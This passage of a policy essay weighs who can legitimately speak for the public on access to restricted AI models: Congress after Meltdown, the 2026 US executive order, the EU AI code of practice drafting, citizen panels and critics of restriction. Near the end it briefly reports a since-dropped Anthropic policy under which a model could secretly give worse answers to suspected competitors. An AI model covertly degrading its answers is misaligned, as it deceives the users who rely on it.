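The US Congress reviewed the Meltdown and Spectre embargo after it ended. House leaders asked seven companies to justify the secrecy, and SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* reported that their replies became public. The Senate held a hearing in July 2018, which Intel declined to attend. Congress had other ways to press the companies, but the Senate committee's chairman preferred not to legislate, according to Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018).

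Companies handled some later chip flaws better. Intel gave Linux developers earlier notice of one, called L1TF, and let everyone involved talk to each other (Gleixner, 2018, *Handling of embargoed security issues*). Arm briefed the US government on another before the news became public (*Hearing "Complex Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities"*, 2018). The review probably helped, though Intel also had to keep working with the developers it had annoyed. Small cloud companies had less leverage over Intel than either the developers or the government, and neither change gave them earlier notice.

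## Speaking for the general public

The members of Congress who questioned Intel about Meltdown had a better claim to speak for the American public than any foundation or trade association, because voters had elected them. But most people who owned an affected computer lived in other countries and couldn't vote for Congress.

The general public is the hardest dispersed group to represent because it has no membership list, its members cannot resign, and nobody can call a meeting of them. By contrast, a foundation can write to the maintainers of 4,000 repositories, and a trade association knows which firms pay its fees.

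One person can also have conflicting interests. A nurse might use an AI model to write small programs for her ward. As a user, she would like the newest model immediately. But a criminal could use the same model to steal her medical records, so she also has reason to want a delay while her hospital fixes its software. As a citizen, she may care most about who makes the decision.

This makes surveys easy to misuse. Suppose 70 percent of people agree that everyone should be able to use the best models, and 70 percent agree that hospitals should first have time to repair their software. At least 40 percent must agree with both. A developer could accurately quote the first result, and a security agency the second.

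The main candidates to speak for people like the nurse are elected governments, advocacy groups and panels of randomly chosen citizens.

### Elected governments

An elected government has the widest mandate, since nearly every adult citizen can vote for or against it. It can also make a developer obey, as the US government did in June 2026 when it barred foreigners from two Anthropic models.

Louise Marie Hurel's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article published soon afterwards by the British defence think tank RUSI, argued that governments increasingly treat access to AI models as a matter of national security, and that a narrow group then decides it with little public debate. Hurel accepted that advanced AI deserves some attention from security officials, and that governments may have good reason to examine a model. Her main objection was that the June executive order relies on a classified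 threshold, so outsiders can't see the criteria. By contrast, the EU's AI Act sets out publicly when the AI Office may demand information from a developer or evaluate its model.

On the day of the order, the White House had stressed in *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) that the framework was voluntary and that the order would help small operators such as rural hospitals. It also denied being in the business of "picking winners and losers".

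Officials have good reason to keep the test's tasks secret, because publishing them would show hostile states which skills the US government considers most dangerous. But that is a poor reason to hide what an organisation must do to become a trusted partner. Attackers would learn very little from a published security standard that hospitals had to meet to qualify. The denial about picking winners is also hard to accept, because the order lets officials help select partners. Later that month Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", as Fortune (2026) reported.

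A government's mandate also stops at its border. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick had told Anthropic he feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Yet the order covered every foreigner, including hospital staff in allied countries. European leaders met President Trump and Anthropic's chief executive at a G7 summit in France that month, but RUSI's article reports that they did not discuss the order. American officials can fairly reply that their voters elected them to protect Americans, so people abroad, such as a patient in Lyon, need someone else to argue for them.

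Governments may also use access for purposes that have little to do with protecting the public. A month before the June order, Leicht predicted in *Cut Off* that the US government would eventually use its control over AI models for wider strategic aims. An intelligence agency that secretly exploits software flaws, for example, would like to know which of them a new model can find before anyone fixes them. A president might also offer or withhold access to gain an advantage in trade talks. The June order confirmed that foreigners could lose a model overnight, but the government gave a security reason, and there is no public evidence that it asked for trade concessions in return.

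Leicht suggested that allied governments offer cheap energy to American data centres in exchange for contracts that guarantee access. A company that broke such a contract could lose the electricity supply to a data centre it had already paid for. This might work for a country with plenty of hydropower but would do little for one that already has blackouts.

Industrial aims could also distort a government's judgment. Hurel noted that Trump and other officials favoured buying stakes in AI companies, after the US government took 10 percent of Intel in 2025. If the government owned part of Anthropic, it would gain financially from every new customer. Voters would then find it harder to tell whether officials had widened access because it was safe or because it was profitable.

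### Advocacy groups and the EU's code of practice

Advocacy groups often know things that politicians and voters don't, such as how software discriminates against job applicants, but the public doesn't elect them. Many took part in 2024 and 2025 when the EU drafted a code of practice for general-purpose AI (models with many uses, such as those behind ChatGPT).

The code explains how developers can meet their obligations under the AI Act. They don't have to sign it. A company that refuses must still obey the Act and show its compliance in another way, as Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) explains.

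The European Commission appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening meeting in September 2024, including developers, campaigners and academics. Participants could join any of four working groups and speak at meetings, and the Commission's rules gave them two weeks to send written comments. The experts received 354 written submissions on the first draft.

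Developers also had separate workshops with the experts. According to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), these were held because the code was mainly addressed to developers. Participants could use what they heard but not reveal who had said it. The Commission promised to send minutes to everyone involved in the drafting.

The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl investigated the process. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* draws on interviews with insiders and on confidential lobbying papers. Sources told the groups that the promised minutes never arrived. In the larger meetings, campaigners submitted questions in advance and other participants voted on them. The organisers normally considered the ten most popular, and participants couldn't unmute themselves to follow up. A writers' organisation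 asked for a full list of participants but didn't get one, so its secretary general looked for allies by writing down the names she saw on screen.

Google complained, correctly, that other participants heavily outnumbered developers. Just over 30 companies were on the list for the developers' workshops. But a company with one seat in a small workshop can explain its position at length, while a campaigner in a meeting of hundreds may never get to speak.

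The European Commission replied that every participant had an equal chance to contribute and used the same channels (Kroet, *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*, 2025). This is hard to reconcile with its announcement of workshops for developers. Its original explanation was better, because developers know which tests are practical and 1,000 people can't hold a detailed technical discussion. But the Commission could still have sent out the minutes and held early workshops for campaigners. It announced its plan for a civil society workshop only with the last draft before the final text (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). One participant said the organisers told campaigners at the workshop that only minor changes were still possible.

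The two campaign groups also complained to the European Ombudsman about consultants who helped run the process. One consultancy, Wavestone, helped French companies adopt Microsoft's AI tools and won a Microsoft award in 2024, according to *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025). Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties don't automatically create a conflict of interest. But insiders said the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments, which could have affected what the experts noticed.

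### What changed in the code

The code's wording moved in both directions. The table's entries for the second and third drafts come from the campaigners' account, and those for the final text come from the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

| Subject | Earlier wording | Later wording | Who gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Second draft: developers of the most advanced models had to assess it | Third draft: optional in most cases | Developers |
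| Fundamental rights | Third draft: on the list of optional risks | Final code: among the types of risk to consider, but not one of the four that developers must always assess | Rights groups, in part |
| Copyright in other people's datasets | Second draft: "due diligence" | Third draft: "reasonable efforts" to obtain information | Developers |
| Authors' machine-readable refusals | Third draft: "best efforts" to respect them | Final code: developers must respect the widely used ones | Authors |
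| Websites that infringe copyright | Third draft: a wider duty to avoid them | Final code: only persistent and repeat infringers | Developers |

Google and Microsoft had asked in identical words for discrimination to become an optional risk, and the third draft made it one. The experts' own reason was that a model has too many uses for its developer to foresee, so the company that uses it, for example to screen job applicants, should answer for discrimination. In 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025), campaigners replied that such risks arise in the model as well as in products built on it. This seems right, because a biased model can spread the same fault to hundreds of hiring products. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) added that the AI Act itself gives discrimination as an example of the risks in question.

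The timing suggests that the companies influenced the third draft, though the experts may have found the argument itself convincing. Campaigners then regained some of what they had lost, with help from current and former members of the European Parliament, who had also objected to the third draft. According to IAPP, Brando Benifei, a member who had helped negotiate the AI Act, said they had secured important provisions on rights and copyright, but that developers had also won "important concessions".

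Because the code was voluntary, developers could threaten not to sign it, an advantage that better-run meetings wouldn't have removed. One campaigner told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" without them. As the drafting neared its end, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) complained in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was again giving a few leading American companies privileged access. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the final version, but Meta had not signed by early August.

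Advocacy groups could make no comparable threat. Reporters Without Borders walked out, but others feared that leaving would produce an even weaker code and that staying would make the process look more legitimate than it was. A group in this position can publish what it asked for and what it got, so that nobody can count its attendance as consent.

Even a fairer process wouldn't have given these groups authority to agree to anything on the public's behalf. The European Writers' Council speaks for authors who want control over their work, while many readers may care more about cheap AI tools. Officials should use advocacy groups to learn about harms they might have missed, and seek other evidence of what most people would accept.

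### Panels of randomly chosen citizens

A citizen panel represents the public by resembling it. Organisers usually choose the members through two lotteries. They first invite thousands of randomly chosen people or households. They then draw a panel from those who accept, matching it to the population in characteristics such as age, sex, region and education.

The second lottery stops graduates or retired people from filling the panel just because they accept more often. But if 10,000 people receive invitations and 400 accept, those 400 may differ from the other 9,600 in ways the organisers didn't measure, such as interest in politics. Paying members and providing childcare reduce this problem but don't remove it.

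Small panels also often miss small groups. If a group makes up 1 percent of the population, a simple random panel of 60 has a 0.99^60, or about 55 percent, chance of including no one from it. A panel of 1,000 would almost certainly include several members, but it would be too large to hold a single conversation. Organisers can invite witnesses from groups missed in the lottery, such as open-source maintainers, without giving them a vote.

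Panel members then hear from and question experts who disagree with each other, talk in small groups with a trained facilitator, and vote on recommendations. This process helps with the nurse's conflicting interests, because she has to consider early access and her hospital's safety together. The organisers still have a lot of influence, since they choose the experts and write the question the panel answers.

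In early 2024 the Belgian government brought 60 randomly chosen people together for three weekends to discuss AI in the EU. They produced nine non-binding messages for European politicians, including a call for better education about AI. EU negotiators had already settled the main content of the AI Act in December 2023, so the panel could influence only later decisions.

AI developers have tried quicker methods. In a 2023 experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults how a chatbot should behave. Participants voted on short statements and could add their own, but couldn't discuss them with each other. They contributed over 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes.

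Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into a set of principles and trained an experimental model on them. About half of these principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. The model did about as well on tests of language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and showed less bias in nine social categories. In 2024 Anthropic adopted one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, for its Claude 3 models.

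OpenAI published a similar exercise in August 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge its models' answers, found that they mostly agreed with its written rules for the models, and changed some rules where they didn't. Both companies adopted some suggestions, but each decided which ones to accept. Neither asked participants who should get a restricted model, a question that would have involved the companies' choice of customers and relations with governments.

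Ireland shows how a panel can have more influence. In 2016 and 2017, 99 randomly chosen citizens discussed the country's constitutional ban on abortion and recommended changing it. The recommendation wasn't binding, but parliament then called a referendum, and in 2018 about two-thirds of voters agreed to remove the ban.

A developer could ask a panel to set a general rule in advance, since holding a referendum on every model would be impractical. For example, members could decide how long hospitals should have to make repairs before a model's general release, and what evidence would justify a longer delay. They wouldn't need to know about any secret flaw. The developer could promise either to follow the rule or to publish its reasons for refusing within 30 days.

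### Moving the decision outside the developer

Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects. The suggestion is limited, because such a body could coordinate repairs and share advice while Anthropic still decided who could use its models.

A stronger proposal would take that choice away from developers. An outside body would write the criteria for access, and a regulator accountable to elected politicians would apply them. Supporters argue that even a simple rule, such as giving a model to trustworthy defenders first, requires political judgments. An American company may think first of the firms that run American infrastructure, while a Kenyan citizen may trust Kenya's own security agency more. If only democracies qualify, someone must decide when an ally that is dismantling its courts no longer counts as a democracy.

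A regulator would have a better mandate for such judgments than a company's staff, but it would also inherit the weaknesses of the government that created it. An American regulator might still neglect foreign patients or put industrial policy first. Fixed terms for its leaders, published reasons and a right of appeal would help it resist pressure from politicians. None of these would give foreigners a vote, so other countries would need a formal role in writing the criteria.

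RUSI's article proposes a step that governments and developers could take sooner, which is to publish what triggers a review of a model and what an organisation must do to become a trusted partner. They would turn these rules into formal standards later. Hurel thinks this would help developers too, because a company negotiating alone with a government has little power to refuse unreasonable demands. It could cite a shared standard when refusing them. But if only the White House and a few developers wrote the standard, it would mostly reflect what they wanted.

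By December 2026 no independent body had taken over access decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI still ran their own programmes, and the US government took part in some choices. The EU's AI Office can evaluate a model's risks but does not choose which hospitals or banks get access to it.

### The argument that restriction is the mistake

Some critics think these proposals would only improve a system that shouldn't exist. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, argued in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that restricting access in the name of safety gives a few companies too much power. He gave the example of an Anthropic policy that could secretly make a model's answers worse for people who seemed to be using it to train a competitor. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski objected less to the policy than to the company's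 assumption that it was entitled to make the decision.

He also thinks secrecy makes AI less safe. Medicine and aviation improved because many people could find mistakes and challenge accepted ideas, and the internet grew because anyone could build on its protocols without asking permission. If only employees of a few companies can study the most advanced models, fewer people will notice the models' flaws.

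Most of the flaws that Anthropic has reported to open-source projects apparently remain unfixed. This gives the argument some support, since a delay protects the public only if people use the time to make repairs. But releasing the model to everyone would also have helped attackers find unfixed flaws. The case for restriction is therefore strongest when the delay is short and comes with money and staff for repairs, and it weakens as freely downloadable models catch up.

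Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and he doesn't want openness regardless of these risks. He proposes a research commons, funded by public and philanthropic money, where scientists from many institutions could work with the best models. University researchers would gain a lot, but someone would still have to decide who could join, and the nurse would have no more say than before.

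Removing the security restrictions wouldn't give everyone equal access either. As Leicht points out, running the most advanced models takes so much computing power that developers struggle to serve all their customers. They would have to ration access by price or choose whom to serve first. Leicht dislikes restricted access as much as Konwinski does, but wants to make it less necessary by building more data centres and protecting society better against attacks.

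Releasing a model to everyone is also a decision made on the public's behalf. If a criminal used the released model to shut down a hospital, the patients would not have agreed to that risk. Critics who want open access for the public's sake therefore have to explain how they know what the public would accept, just as developers who restrict access do.
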